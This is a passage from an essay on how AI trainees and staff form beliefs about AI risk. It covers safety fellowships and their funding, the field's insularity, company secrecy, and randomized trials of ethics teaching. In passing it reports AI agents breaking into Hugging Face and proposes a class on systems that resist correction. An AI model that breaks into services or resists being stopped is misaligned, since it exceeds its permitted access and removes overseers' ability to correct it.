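No published survey appears to follow the same AI trainees over time. AI Impacts has asked the same questions more than once, but of different people. The share of its respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49 per cent in 2016 to 68 per cent in 2022 and 70 per cent in 2023. This rise could come from new people entering the field as well as from people changing their minds.

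*Introducing LEAP* describes the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which collects experts' forecasts about AI. Following these experts can show how established people respond to new events, but they have already finished their training. Yu and colleagues recommend studies that follow students through their courses and into work. Such a study could adapt a method from Bao, who asked scientists how likely they were to use social science in their own work on AI and how likely most AI scientists were to do so. Asking students a similar pair of questions about alignment would record both their own opinions and what they think their colleagues believe.

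### How well the answers have aged

Some of the beliefs recorded in these surveys are out of date because AI has advanced so much since. In October 2023, respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey expected AI to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics around the middle of the century, 20 years after it could write a bestselling novel. The first signs that mathematics would come sooner appeared within a year. Grace and colleagues note that a report of April 2024 still placed AI behind people in competition mathematics. Three months later, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

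Researchers did not become more worried about risk the last time their forecasts of AI progress shifted sharply. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, the date by which respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 50 per cent chance of arriving moved from 2060 to 2047. The median probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5 per cent, the same as in 2016, and the average fell from 14 to 9 per cent. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024 and described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

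Progress since Field's survey affects some reasons for dismissing alignment more than others. Forty-two per cent of respondents agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, and only 27 per cent thought that existing machine learning methods could produce it. Researchers who relied on those beliefs have had good reason to reconsider. Thirty-five per cent thought that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. That is a claim about control, and more capable systems put it to a harder test but don't by themselves refute it.

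## How AI safety programmes and AI companies shape newcomers

AI safety programmes are courses, student groups and fellowships set up to bring people into work on the risks of advanced AI. A student who worries about alignment can now use them to go from introductory reading to a paid job without a doctorate or a sympathetic supervisor. Many of these jobs are at AI companies, which have their own norms. People in both the programmes and the companies hold views that are unusual elsewhere, but it is unclear how many held those views before they arrived.

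### From a reading group to a job

In 2021 a handful of people at Cambridge who wanted to work on AI safety could find no courses or career paths and few people to talk to, so they started reading groups. The groups grew into BlueDot Impact, which reports that it has trained over 7,000 people in AI safety, governance and biosecurity, and that hundreds of its graduates work at Anthropic, DeepMind and the UK government's AI Security Institute.

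Student groups are another way into AI safety. Kairos, a nonprofit founded in 2024, funds and mentors the people who organise them, and has gone from supporting 15 organisers a semester to more than 100. It also runs SPAR, which matches beginners with a researcher for a first project. One SPAR round in 2026 drew 6,000 applications, up from 2,400 six months earlier. Many applicants were already worried about AI before SPAR taught them anything, and said that recent events had triggered their interest, such as OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

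The later stages recruit from the earlier ones. *This summer, four more ML4Good bootcamps are coming to Europe!* advertises bootcamps of about 20 people for applicants who want to make an impact in AI safety and have already taken a first step, such as finishing a BlueDot course or going to a student group's events. Someone who took the course and found it unconvincing is unlikely to apply. Bootcamp participants will therefore be more worried about AI risk, on average, than course participants, even if neither programme changes anyone's mind.

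The next step is a fellowship. Of the fellowship programmes, MATS publishes the most about itself. MATS (2026) reports that it had about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 and made about 120 offers. Fellows work for 12 weeks with a mentor from an organisation such as Anthropic, OpenAI or the AI Security Institute, either in Berkeley, in London or online, according to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*. They receive 15,000 dollars plus housing, meals and travel. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, says that 80 per cent of the alumni who finished before 2025 work on AI safety.

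Anthropic runs its own fellowship, which it launched as a pilot for 10 to 15 people. Anthropic reports in its latest call for applicants that more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and that over 35 per cent of fellows in past cohorts joined the company full-time. Mentors pitch project ideas, and fellows choose one and help shape it. The arrangement fits Lave and Wenger's account of learning, since established members decide which tasks a newcomer may do. It also gives the company four months to watch how someone works and thinks before offering them a job.

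### Who pays for the route

Coefficient Giving, known until recently as Open Philanthropy, funds much of this. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that it gave 400 million dollars to AI safety in 2025, close to three-quarters of the total from the funders listed. The estimate for 2026 is 1 billion dollars, but that is only a little over half of the total, because Longview Philanthropy and the OpenAI Foundation plan to give far more than before. These figures are rough, and some of the money may be counted twice.

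Coefficient Giving has committed 50 million dollars to Kairos over two years, and Kidd describes MATS as "well-funded" by the same foundation. A student could join a group, complete a SPAR project and become a MATS fellow with Coefficient Giving paying for each step. This could influence what groups teach even if the foundation never tells anybody what to think. An organiser who needs a grant renewed could guess that a term of sessions on existential risk will look more relevant to the foundation than a term on biased hiring tools, though it is unknown whether organisers reason this way.

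### Agreement before the first day

MATS wants applicants who work on AI safety "for the right reasons", and has tried to measure this. Applicants for summer 2026 put a list of AI risks in order and received a score from 0 to 100 for how closely their order matched a reference order. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* compares these scores with mentors' rankings of the applicants they were willing to take, and with the offers, which went to people near the top of those rankings.

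| Applicants, by agreement with the reference order | Average score | Ranked by at least one mentor | Approximate number ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 40.5 | 3.8% | 17 |
| Second fifth | 57.9 | 5.3% | 23 |
| Middle fifth | 69.7 | 8.4% | 37 |
| Fourth fifth | 81.2 | 10.5% | 47 |
| Highest fifth | 94.8 | 15.1% | 64 |

The last column can be calculated from the others and the size of each group. About a third of the applicants mentors ranked came from the highest-scoring fifth, and fewer than a tenth came from the lowest. All applicants averaged about 69, while ranked applicants averaged about 77. New fellows would be closer to MATS's view of AI risk than the whole applicant pool, even before the fellowship began.

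The score is still a weak guide to who gets in. An applicant whom a mentor ranked has a higher score than one whom nobody ranked about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. MATS concludes that most of the effect comes from the early rounds, before mentors see any applicants. Its own data don't support this very well, because the figure was still 61 per cent among the 791 applicants for empirical research who reached the final round.

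Mentors may not have been looking for agreement. Applicants who know the usual order of risks have probably read more of the field's research, and may write better applications as a result. Others may have worked out which order the fellowship wanted and given it. Because the answers counted towards admission, they are weak evidence of what applicants believed.

Agreement with the programme's mission continues to count after admission. Mentors rate fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and "mission alignment", according to MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*. The four ratings are so closely correlated that MATS thinks mentors are mostly recording one overall impression. A fellow who has come to doubt the case for existential risk might reasonably keep quiet about it, since saying so could lower her other ratings as well as the one for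 mission alignment. No evidence shows that mentors have marked anyone down for expressing such doubts.

However, MATS doesn't seem to do much to teach fellows particular opinions about AI risk. The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* describes discussions of AI safety strategy and meetings with the Bay Area's safety researchers, but fellows come to do research and have generally shown less interest in strategy workshops and reading groups than in seminars. In a 2025 MATS survey, alumni most often said the programme had improved their technical skill (32 people), strengthened their CV (30) and given them professional connections (24). None of the named answers was a change of mind about AI risk, though the questionnaire may not have offered that option.

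### The charge that the field talks to itself

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024), is the best-known academic criticism of this route. An epistemic culture is a group's way of producing knowledge and deciding what counts as knowledge. The researchers examined four places where people in AI safety do this: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue in the abstract that several overlapping communities have merged into one, whose members recruit newcomers and produce knowledge in ways that reinforce each other.

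Ahmed and colleagues open with an imagined student. She joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, and finds forums that discuss how to do the most good. She takes a job at a company that builds language models, and in her spare time uses the same forums to read research on making those models safer. At each step, the people who introduce her to ideas also offer her friendship, advice and work. Ahmed and colleagues also describe how much money the FTX Foundation's Future Fund provided in 2022, before the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt.

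If this account is right, agreement within AI safety is weaker evidence than it appears, because many people may have adopted their views from the same few writers. Transformer, an AI publication whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reached a similar conclusion in *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, which describes funders, researchers and company staff who share offices, friends and partners in a few cities. Even researchers who work on alignment for a living still have to earn the trust of existing members to join the Alignment Forum, a discussion site.

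People in the field mostly defend this by citing speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been choosing people for a new team, said it is much easier to take on somebody he already knows than to vet a stranger. The AI researcher David Krueger once asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places. One common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

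People who reply this way accept that the community is closed and explain why. A better defence is that its members disagree in public. For example, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the popularity of mechanistic interpretability (attempts to work out what happens inside a model) misguided, and blamed it partly on Anthropic's leaders and on grantmakers. Researchers in ordinary machine learning also share conferences, employers and funders.

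The four places that Ahmed and colleagues studied show what a newcomer encounters, but not what she believed beforehand. The imagined student was already looking for people who shared her interest in ethics.

### A group in which 25 per cent is ordinary

In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers who were about to attend a meeting on existential risk estimated the chance that humanity would die out or permanently lose power before 2100. The median was 25 per cent and the mean 34 per cent. The lowest answer, 5 per cent, matched the median Grace and colleagues found when they asked AI researchers about extinction or similar disempowerment through AI, although the 2026 question covered every cause and set a deadline.

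These answers are opinions rather than norms, but they suggest what a newcomer would find easy to say. A newcomer who put the risk at 1 per cent would be giving a lower estimate than everyone who answered and would probably have to explain it, whereas in an ordinary computer vision laboratory she would have to explain an estimate of 25 per cent.

The group agreed less about where the danger comes from. Seventy-three per cent wanted more effort on the risk that people use AI to seize power, but the group leaned very slightly towards less effort on the risk that AI systems take over by themselves. So members seem to be expected to take catastrophe seriously, but can disagree about alignment.

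One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they held particular views, given them memos by prominent members to read, and then presented the poll as agreement among leaders. The organiser answered that an event about existential risk naturally attracts people who worry about it, and that many had probably answered the poll before reading any of the memos. This is a fair defence of the meeting, but it also implies that selection explains much of the result, since people who put the risk at one in a thousand seldom make a career of reducing it.

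Norms are easier to see when someone breaks them. After three people left a forecasting organisation for a venture that critics expected to speed up AI, a member of the community called such behaviour incredibly damaging to trust and asked how a funder should now view their former employer. The critic argued that forecasters need colleagues with different opinions, but that hiring people who worry less about AI works only if they don't later use what they learned to profit from the AI boom. A young researcher who read this would learn that she may doubt the danger, within limits, and that some career moves could damage her friends' reputations as well as her own.

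### Seventeen programmes without a comparison group

AI safety programmes cite their alumni's jobs as evidence that the programmes work. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, audited 17 of them, including MATS, SPAR, BlueDot and the Anthropic Fellows. None had published a comparison of participants with similar people who didn't take part. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. BlueDot says a quarter of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months", but doesn't define an impactful role.

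MATS publishes more than most programmes. In one of its alumni surveys, which 46 per cent answered, 30 per cent of respondents said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters considers this possibly the most important finding in the audit, because people that keen might well have gone into alignment research anyway. Jamie Bernardi, who used to run BlueDot's AI safety course, made the same point in 2024, writing that "people take your course because they're already interested in the topic".

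As a remedy, Thomas-Walters proposes a regression discontinuity design. Every programme scores its applicants and admits those above a cutoff. People just above and just below the cutoff should be nearly alike, so if those admitted are much more often working on AI safety 18 months later, the programme probably made the difference. The scores already exist, and most of the outcomes are visible on public profiles. The groups near any single cutoff are small, so several programmes would have to pool their data.

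Kidd replied in the discussion of the audit that MATS aims to get strong people into safety careers faster, and doesn't claim that all of them would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Kidd objected to admitting some applicants by lottery because there may be only a few years before AI matches human abilities, and because mentors, who volunteer their time, want the best fellows. Neither objection applies to looking up what happened to people MATS has already rejected. A commenter who works with the ML4Good bootcamps raised a better objection, that a bootcamp of 15 exists mainly for its best three participants, whom a comparison of applicants near the admission cutoff would miss. Thomas-Walters answered that the best three are also the most likely to have succeeded without help.

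Jobs are only part of what matters for norms. A programme could change what its fellows do about their opinions without changing the opinions themselves, by giving a worried student a salary, a mentor and a research question. Several of the researchers Gates interviewed had asked for these. To learn about beliefs as well, researchers would have to ask applicants on both sides of the admissions cutoff the same questions about AI risk after the decision, and tell them that nobody at the programme would see their answers.

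### Practitioners who put responsibility elsewhere

Most people who build AI never take part in a safety programme, and learn from their employers who is expected to worry about its risks. Orr and Davis (2020), in *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, interviewed 21 people in Australia, seven each from companies, government and universities. The interviewees' work included chatbots, self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. Orr and Davis left "ethics" undefined so that interviewees would use their own idea of it.

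All 21 practitioners in Orr and Davis's study called ethics a critical part of their work, but they placed much of the responsibility for it with others. One compared the work to making guns for soldiers. They looked first to the law, and one practitioner said that asking whether something is ethical is "nice to think about" but that the priority is whether it is legal. They looked next to their employer, and then to the client, a term that Orr and Davis also use for senior executives and research funders. After release, they assigned responsibility to users and even to the machines, since a system that learns can do things its designers didn't foresee.

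The engineers who spoke to Orr and Davis kept some of the responsibility for themselves, because only they understood the technical choices. One said that somebody else always sets the task but leaves the method to the engineers. Another said that accountability never comes up in discussions with clients, who don't know enough about algorithms to ask. A client who doesn't understand the system leaves ethics to the engineer, while the engineer leaves it to the client because the client is paying. As a result, a foreseeable harm may go unexamined even when both behave reasonably.

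Orr and Davis found that practitioners often felt guided and protected by company values they couldn't recite. One private-sector practitioner called their company "highly, highly ethical" and said that its motto drove everything it did, but couldn't remember what the letters of the motto stood for. The most important lesson a newcomer learns in the first months may be that somebody has already thought about the ethics. When young, Krueger made the same assumption about senior researchers.

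The interviews took place once, with volunteers, before 2020, and can't show where these habits came from. The engineering students who mentioned "the legal team" already held a similar view before many of them had a permanent job, so the workplace may only confirm it.

In later interviews, people described problems they felt unable to fix. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, surveyed 115 software practitioners and interviewed 21. Their concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist. Company incentives limited what they could do, as did insecure jobs, visas or pay. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed employees whose job was to bring ethics into products. These employees struggled to get attention in companies organised around launches, had trouble expressing their work in the metrics managers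 used to judge success, and lost allies when reorganisations broke up teams. They also took a personal risk when they raised an issue. A junior engineer who watches a colleague in that position learns that raising ethical issues can hurt a person's chances of promotion. That lesson may outweigh the company's ethics training, which had little measurable effect on practising engineers.

### Secrecy, shares and public letters

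An AI company can also shape what its researchers choose to study. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's papers and blog posts were reviewed by an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff, whose comments mostly concerned how a text would look. The former employee said that researchers who don't expect to get permission to publish something ask why they should spend time on it. Another former researcher at the company said that claims about how good AI will be face a much lower bar than claims about its downsides.

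This is close to a textbook case of a hidden curriculum. Without anyone forbidding a topic, a new researcher sees which drafts come back with long comments and picks a different project next time. But the evidence comes from a few former employees, who may have left because they were unhappy. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, instead remembers being relatively free of commercial pressure.

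Pay can have a similar effect, since much of it comes as shares. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign a promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report. Until then, an employee who thought the company was careless about risk had a large financial reason to keep quiet about it, even after leaving.

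Some employees have spoken publicly all the same. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism, to set up an anonymous way to report risks to the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish staff who go public when other channels fail. Six signed anonymously, including all four who then worked at OpenAI, evidently because they expected that signing openly would harm them.

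Other letters concern different risks. In May 2024, nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5 per cent of its staff, signed a letter against the company's military contracts. That September, more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies supported a California bill on the safety of large models, but the governor vetoed it. In February 2026, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI asked the companies not to let the US military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight.

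The letters show that AI companies have not trained all their staff to be silent, but they are weak evidence about the majority, who did not sign. Someone who doesn't sign may disagree, worry about their visa, or never have seen the letter. Companies also rarely teach staff to object to their contracts, so a signature is more likely to reflect a view the person brought to the job than one the company taught.

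### What Anthropic's staff survey measures

Anthropic is unusual in having surveyed its own employees and published the results. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares the answers of staff and American adults to mostly the same questions. *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults took part. Ninety-one per cent of staff expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of the public. More than half of staff expect AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current job by then, compared with 5 per cent of American workers.

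A simpler explanation than company culture is that staff see larger gains from AI every day, which gives them grounds to expect more. In the survey, 59 per cent of staff said that AI cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26 per cent of Americans who use AI at work. In both groups, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Staff seem to start from different expectations about AI but reason about jobs much as other people do.

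People who expect rapid progress are also more likely to apply to Anthropic, and the company asks for a related outlook in its fellows. USC Viterbi's *Apply today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a university careers office notice, lists strong Python programming and an interest in the company's mission of reducing potentially catastrophic consequences of AI.

The main findings that Sacher and colleagues report don't concern danger. An employee who expects a Nobel-level AI by 2030 may be delighted or frightened, and may or may not think Anthropic is handling it well. The findings also don't cover whether colleagues welcome objections. They compare staff with the public, whereas this section needs a comparison of people in their first week with the same people two years later. O'Donovan and colleagues did ask about worries, and found no clear difference between firms and universities on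 existential risk.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that junior posts make up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring than before, and that managers increasingly look for autonomy and judgement over technical expertise. By August 2026, AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Lave and Wenger's newcomers learned a group's norms through simple, low-risk tasks, which are the easiest to give to an agent. If other companies follow, their staff's beliefs about risk will depend more on whom they hire, and new employees will bring more of those beliefs from universities, fellowships and previous jobs.

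### How recruits at Livermore came to accept weapons work

Nobody appears to have published a study that follows new staff through their first years at a leading AI company. The nearest comparison is *Nuclear Rites* (1996), based on Hugh Gusterson's fieldwork in the late 1980s among nuclear weapons designers at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. Gusterson, an anthropologist, had previously campaigned against nuclear weapons.

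Gusterson had to explain why thoughtful people worked on nuclear weapons, which he had thought indefensible. Some were liberals, and some had opposed the Vietnam War. Many had come for interesting physics, good equipment and a secure salary. After joining, they waited for a security clearance, learned what they could not discuss at home, and took on more responsibility in preparing nuclear tests, which Gusterson compares to rites of initiation. They came to believe that the weapons existed to prevent war, so building them well saved lives, and that decisions about using them belonged to elected politicians.

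An AI company can similarly argue to recruits that powerful AI is coming whatever any one company does, so it is better for careful people to build it first. Transformer calls the public version of this argument "safety-washing". Many employees sincerely believe it, as the weapons designers did, and it could be true. It lets a newcomer stay worried about AI and feel that building it is the responsible response. A company that uses this argument can therefore hire people from the safety programmes without having to persuade them that the danger is imaginary.

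The comparison has limits. Livermore's designers could say that no one had used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, whereas more than a billion people use AI. They also had few other places to design weapons, while an AI researcher can easily change employers. Gusterson's best evidence that Livermore changed people is that they arrived with varied politics and came to agree about deterrence. But he met most of them after they had joined, so he had to rely on their memories, and physicists who found the work abhorrent presumably never applied.

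At MATS, people who already agreed were more likely to get in, which is direct evidence of selection. There is less evidence of any kind about the companies. Kidd thinks that many operations jobs at safety organisations don't need "deep mission alignment", though leaders and people who work independently benefit greatly from it. This suggests an inexpensive way to test whether working at an AI company changes people's views. An accountant or recruiter who joins for the salary has had less reason to agree with the company beforehand than a safety researcher has. If the accountants' views on AI risk move towards the researchers' over two years, and those of accountants at an ordinary software company don't, working at the AI company has probably changed them. Asking them again after they leave would show whether the change lasts.

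## Trials of courses and arguments

People who choose an ethics elective or an AI safety fellowship often cared about the subject already, which makes it hard to tell what the teaching changed. Assigning people at random should make the two groups similar at the start, so a later difference between them probably comes from the teaching. Few people who teach AI ethics or AI safety have tested their work this way. The existing randomized trials tested something smaller than a course, such as a short text or a reminder.

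### Four texts for AI experts

Field's survey of AI experts, which found them divided over whether advanced AI would be a tool or an agent, also included an experiment. Each respondent received one of four texts at random, each of which took under five minutes to read. The first was Stuart Russell's summary of the case for worrying about alignment. The second was from Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a warning mostly about other technologies. The third was a vivid near-future scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. The fourth, a *Wired* article on blocking malicious uses of AI, was the control because it mentions neither AGI nor existential risk. Respondents rated the same nine statements before and after reading, including one about whether people overstate catastrophic risks from AI.

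Field found that readers moved slightly towards concern, but no text had a statistically significant effect. Readers found Russell's excerpt the most plausible. Some disputed what they had read, and one complained that if trends could be extended so simply, he would be rich from the stock market. Field suggests that experts hold coherent worldviews and may be defensive about them.

The experiment was too small to support that conclusion. Only 87 of the 111 respondents got past the reading, and Field doesn't report how many read each text. An even split would give about 22 people per text. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 1 point on the five-point scale, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between one text and the control would extend about 0.6 points either way. Russell's excerpt could have moved its readers by a third of a point without the experiment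 detecting it. The loss of 24 people may also have made the groups less alike, if some texts put off more readers than others.

### An appeal to work with social scientists

Bao's experiment was large enough to make a null result more informative. It concerned a possible norm of AI research, that people who build AI should use social science findings. Bao randomly assigned the AI scientists in the 2022 survey to one of four conditions. One group read a two-paragraph editorial titled "We should collaborate with social scientists", supposedly from the AI journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Another read a version attributed to *Nature Human Behaviour* and titled "AI scientists should collaborate with us". A third read about gene-edited crops, and the fourth read nothing. The main analyses cover 2,126 and 2,150 people, or a little over 530 per condition if the split was even.

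Neither appeal changed how likely the scientists thought they were to use social science in their own work. In Bao's regression, people who read the AI journal's editorial scored 0.05 points lower than those who read nothing, with a standard error of 0.06. That makes a rise of more than about 0.07 points unlikely, and even that would be tiny compared with the answers' standard deviation of about 1.1. However, about a third of each group couldn't name the journal afterwards, so many may have skimmed the text.

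The appeal from outside the field, the *Nature Human Behaviour* version, made scientists think it less likely, rather than more, that most AI scientists would use social science. Its readers scored 0.19 points below those who read about crops and 0.15 below those who read nothing, or between a seventh and a fifth of a standard deviation. A reader could reasonably infer from "AI scientists should collaborate with us" that AI scientists don't collaborate with social scientists.

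Bao recommends making such appeals in AI journals and avoiding the language of outsiders. At best, this would avoid a small harm, since the AI journal's editorial did no better than no editorial. Bao also doesn't report a significant difference between the two appeals. They differed in both journal and wording, so it is unclear which mattered. Still, the result is a reason to be careful about teaching responsibility by complaining that the field lacks it, because newcomers may remember the complaint as a description of how their colleagues behave.

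### A reminder about bias, tested on code

Both of those experiments recorded opinions and intentions. *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) examined the algorithms built by about 400 machine learning programmers. Roughly 80 per cent were taking a bootcamp at a large research university, where the task was graded homework, and the rest were freelancers. Each programmer had to write an algorithm that predicts people's mathematical ability from the biographical details on a job application, then apply it to 20,000 new people whose real test scores the researchers knew.

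The researchers randomly assigned the programmers to four groups. The first group received training data from an unrepresentative sample of people, and the second received data from a representative sample. The third received the unrepresentative data and a non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased. The fourth received the same data and reminder, plus a plain-language paper on how to correct for unrepresentative data.

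The reminder made the algorithms more accurate, mainly by making their errors less variable rather than by reducing bias. Most programmers who received the technical paper didn't follow its advice, and their algorithms were worse than those of programmers who got only the reminder. Those who understood the advice did reduce bias, but they weren't a random subset and may have been better programmers. Clean data reduced bias more than anything else, and Cowgill and colleagues attribute a third of its benefit to the extra effort programmers made when their data were good.

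This is the strongest available evidence on whether a brief lesson changes trainees' work, because trainees were assigned at random and the results didn't rely on their own reports. It suggests that a programmer can take a warning seriously, work more carefully and still leave the problem in place. The researchers also found no sign that women, members of minorities or people with low scores on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased code. Recruiting different people might therefore do little to reduce bias in each person's code, although averaging the predictions of a man and a woman did improve accuracy.

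The experiment covered one task and one kind of harm, and the homework came too soon after the reminder to show whether the lesson lasted. A similar trial could test alignment teaching. A random half of the students would take a class on systems that resist correction, and then every student would build a software agent for a grade. The researchers would count how many students in each half checked whether their agent could be stopped.

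### Toronto's comparison group

Many computing departments now put short ethics modules, often taught by philosophers, inside technical courses. Diane Horton and colleagues at the University of Toronto evaluated two modules in a second programming course in early 2021. The modules covered contact tracing in the pandemic, which sets privacy against public health. Students had to argue for the interests of an assigned group, such as health professionals. The comparison group took a different second programming course without the modules.

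*Notes on : ‘Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses’*, a reader's summary of the study, reports students' scores on six questions about their interest in ethical issues and their confidence in dealing with them, with a maximum total of 42. Scores rose from 28.1 to 32.4 among the 217 students who had the modules, and from 27.9 to 28.2 among the 624 who didn't. The students who had the modules gained 3.9 points more, or about two-thirds of a step per question.

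The comparison group makes it unlikely that students' scores would have risen as much anyway, for instance because of the news. But other differences between the courses, including the lecturers, could have contributed to the gains. The students also differed. Women made up 38 per cent of the comparison group and 24 per cent of the students with modules, though the groups' similar starting scores are some reassurance. A more basic limit is that the questions measured interest and confidence, and a student can become more confident about ethical problems without getting better at spotting them.

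In a later study of students who had ethics modules in several courses, Horton's team found that more modules were not necessarily better. According to the abstract in the Embedded Ethics Education Initiative's *Publications and Presentations*, a modest number spread over a degree may be enough to keep students' attitudes and confidence high. That is encouraging for a department with a crowded timetable if its goal is to improve students' attitudes and confidence.

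### Small shifts at Northeastern

In *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education*, Kopec, Magnani and colleagues (2022) studied modules at Northeastern University in Boston. They had no comparison group, but they published their hypotheses and rules for excluding data in advance, so they could not choose the most flattering analysis later. The modules ran in autumn 2021 in five courses, including ones on AI, machine learning and language processing. Most took two 100-minute classes. In the AI course, students discussed whom a self-driving car should protect in a crash, then looked for sources of bias in systems such as facial recognition. They finished with a roughly one-hour assignment on the people an AI application would affect.

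The modules were designed to counter beliefs the instructors had often heard in class. Students thought of technologies as neutral tools, left moral questions to compliance staff, or assumed that anything legal was acceptable. Goldenkoff and Cech's master's students and Orr and Davis's practitioners held similar beliefs. The researchers matched before-and-after answers for 189 of the 431 enrolled students.

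| Statement (1 = strongly disagree, 5 = strongly agree) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All technology design involves values at multiple points | 3.87 | 4.21 |
| Designers should consider the moral implications of each choice | 4.57 | 4.65 |
| Any design choice that the law fully permits is morally permissible | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| Designers need to engage with experts from a range of disciplines | 4.54 | 4.61 |
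| Before enrolling, I was sure I wanted to study computing | 3.63 | 3.71 |

The last statement served as a check, because a module can't change how sure students were before they enrolled. Its average still rose by 0.08, as much as the average for considering moral implications. After the researchers compared the other changes with this rise, only those on values in design and on the law remained significant.

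Students' views may have been hard to change because most already agreed. Before the module, 64 per cent strongly agreed that designers should consider the moral implications of each choice, so their scores couldn't rise. But students can agree with this in general and still expect a compliance department to do it. A question about who should act on a particular failed test would leave more room for disagreement.

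Students were more positive when asked directly about the module. Their average agreement that it had motivated them to address ethical concerns in their careers was 4.03. To check for flattery, Kopec and colleagues also asked whether the module had improved the students' programming, and average agreement was 2.58. This is a weak check, because a student who wanted to please an ethics teacher would have no reason to say the module had improved their programming.

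Some evaluations measure only whether students liked the teaching. *Embedded EthiCS* (2018) describes the pilot of a similar programme at Harvard and reports that over 80 per cent of students in every course found the sessions interesting. A department needs this information before it expands a programme, but it does not show that the sessions changed anything.

### An evening on extinction at Harvard

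None of these modules was about alignment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) comes closest to testing teaching on that subject. It describes a public event at Harvard in March 2026, where Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that models trained on human writing may understand human values better than other kinds of AI would. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes.

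About 180 people attended the event, and 89 answered matching surveys before and after it. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50 to 70 per cent. This exaggerates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median could only move from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Fifty-four people didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

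The change depended on how much people said they already knew about the arguments. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about them.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
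| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

This pattern could reconcile the Harvard result with Field's. People who have already heard an argument have less to learn from hearing it again, and many of Field's experts knew about alignment. But the "expert level" row includes only ten people, two of whom lowered their estimates. People also rated their familiarity after the event, when those who had just been persuaded might have felt they had known little before.

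The Harvard audience was unusual from the start. AI researchers in Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey gave a median answer of 5 per cent to a similar question that didn't ask them to assume unimpeded development. Before Soares spoke, 93 per cent of the Harvard group agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 96 per cent agreed afterwards. A sceptical audience might have reacted very differently. Only 13 of the 89 were students, so the event is weak evidence about trainees.

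People also became more confident in their estimates, and those whose estimates rose tended to gain more confidence. Kestin and Soares take this as evidence that people updated their beliefs, but social pressure in a room full of worried people could have the same effect. The survey was anonymous, which reduces that pressure, but the researchers were also the speaker and the moderator, and they did not survey the audience again a month later. Gates's follow-up suggests that such changes may sometimes last.

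No published study appears to test in this way whether an AI safety course changes what participants believe or do. A course could run the Harvard survey on its first and last days at almost no cost.

### Sixteen students at Michigan

Erin Cech and Cynthia Finelli taught a course at the University of Michigan on what engineers should do after noticing a danger (*Learning to be Public Welfare Watchdogs*, 2025). The one-credit elective met for two hours a week over seven weeks in autumn 2024. Eleven master's students and five undergraduates took it.

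The first of its three modules covered engineers' responsibilities to the public. Students compared a professional code of ethics with the ethics statements of companies such as Google and Palantir, and looked for what the companies had left out. They also discussed things that had troubled them at work or in a laboratory. The second module was in effect a class on the hidden curriculum, and covered obstacles including crowded degree programs, company training that focuses on avoiding lawsuits, and the belief that social questions aren't real engineering.

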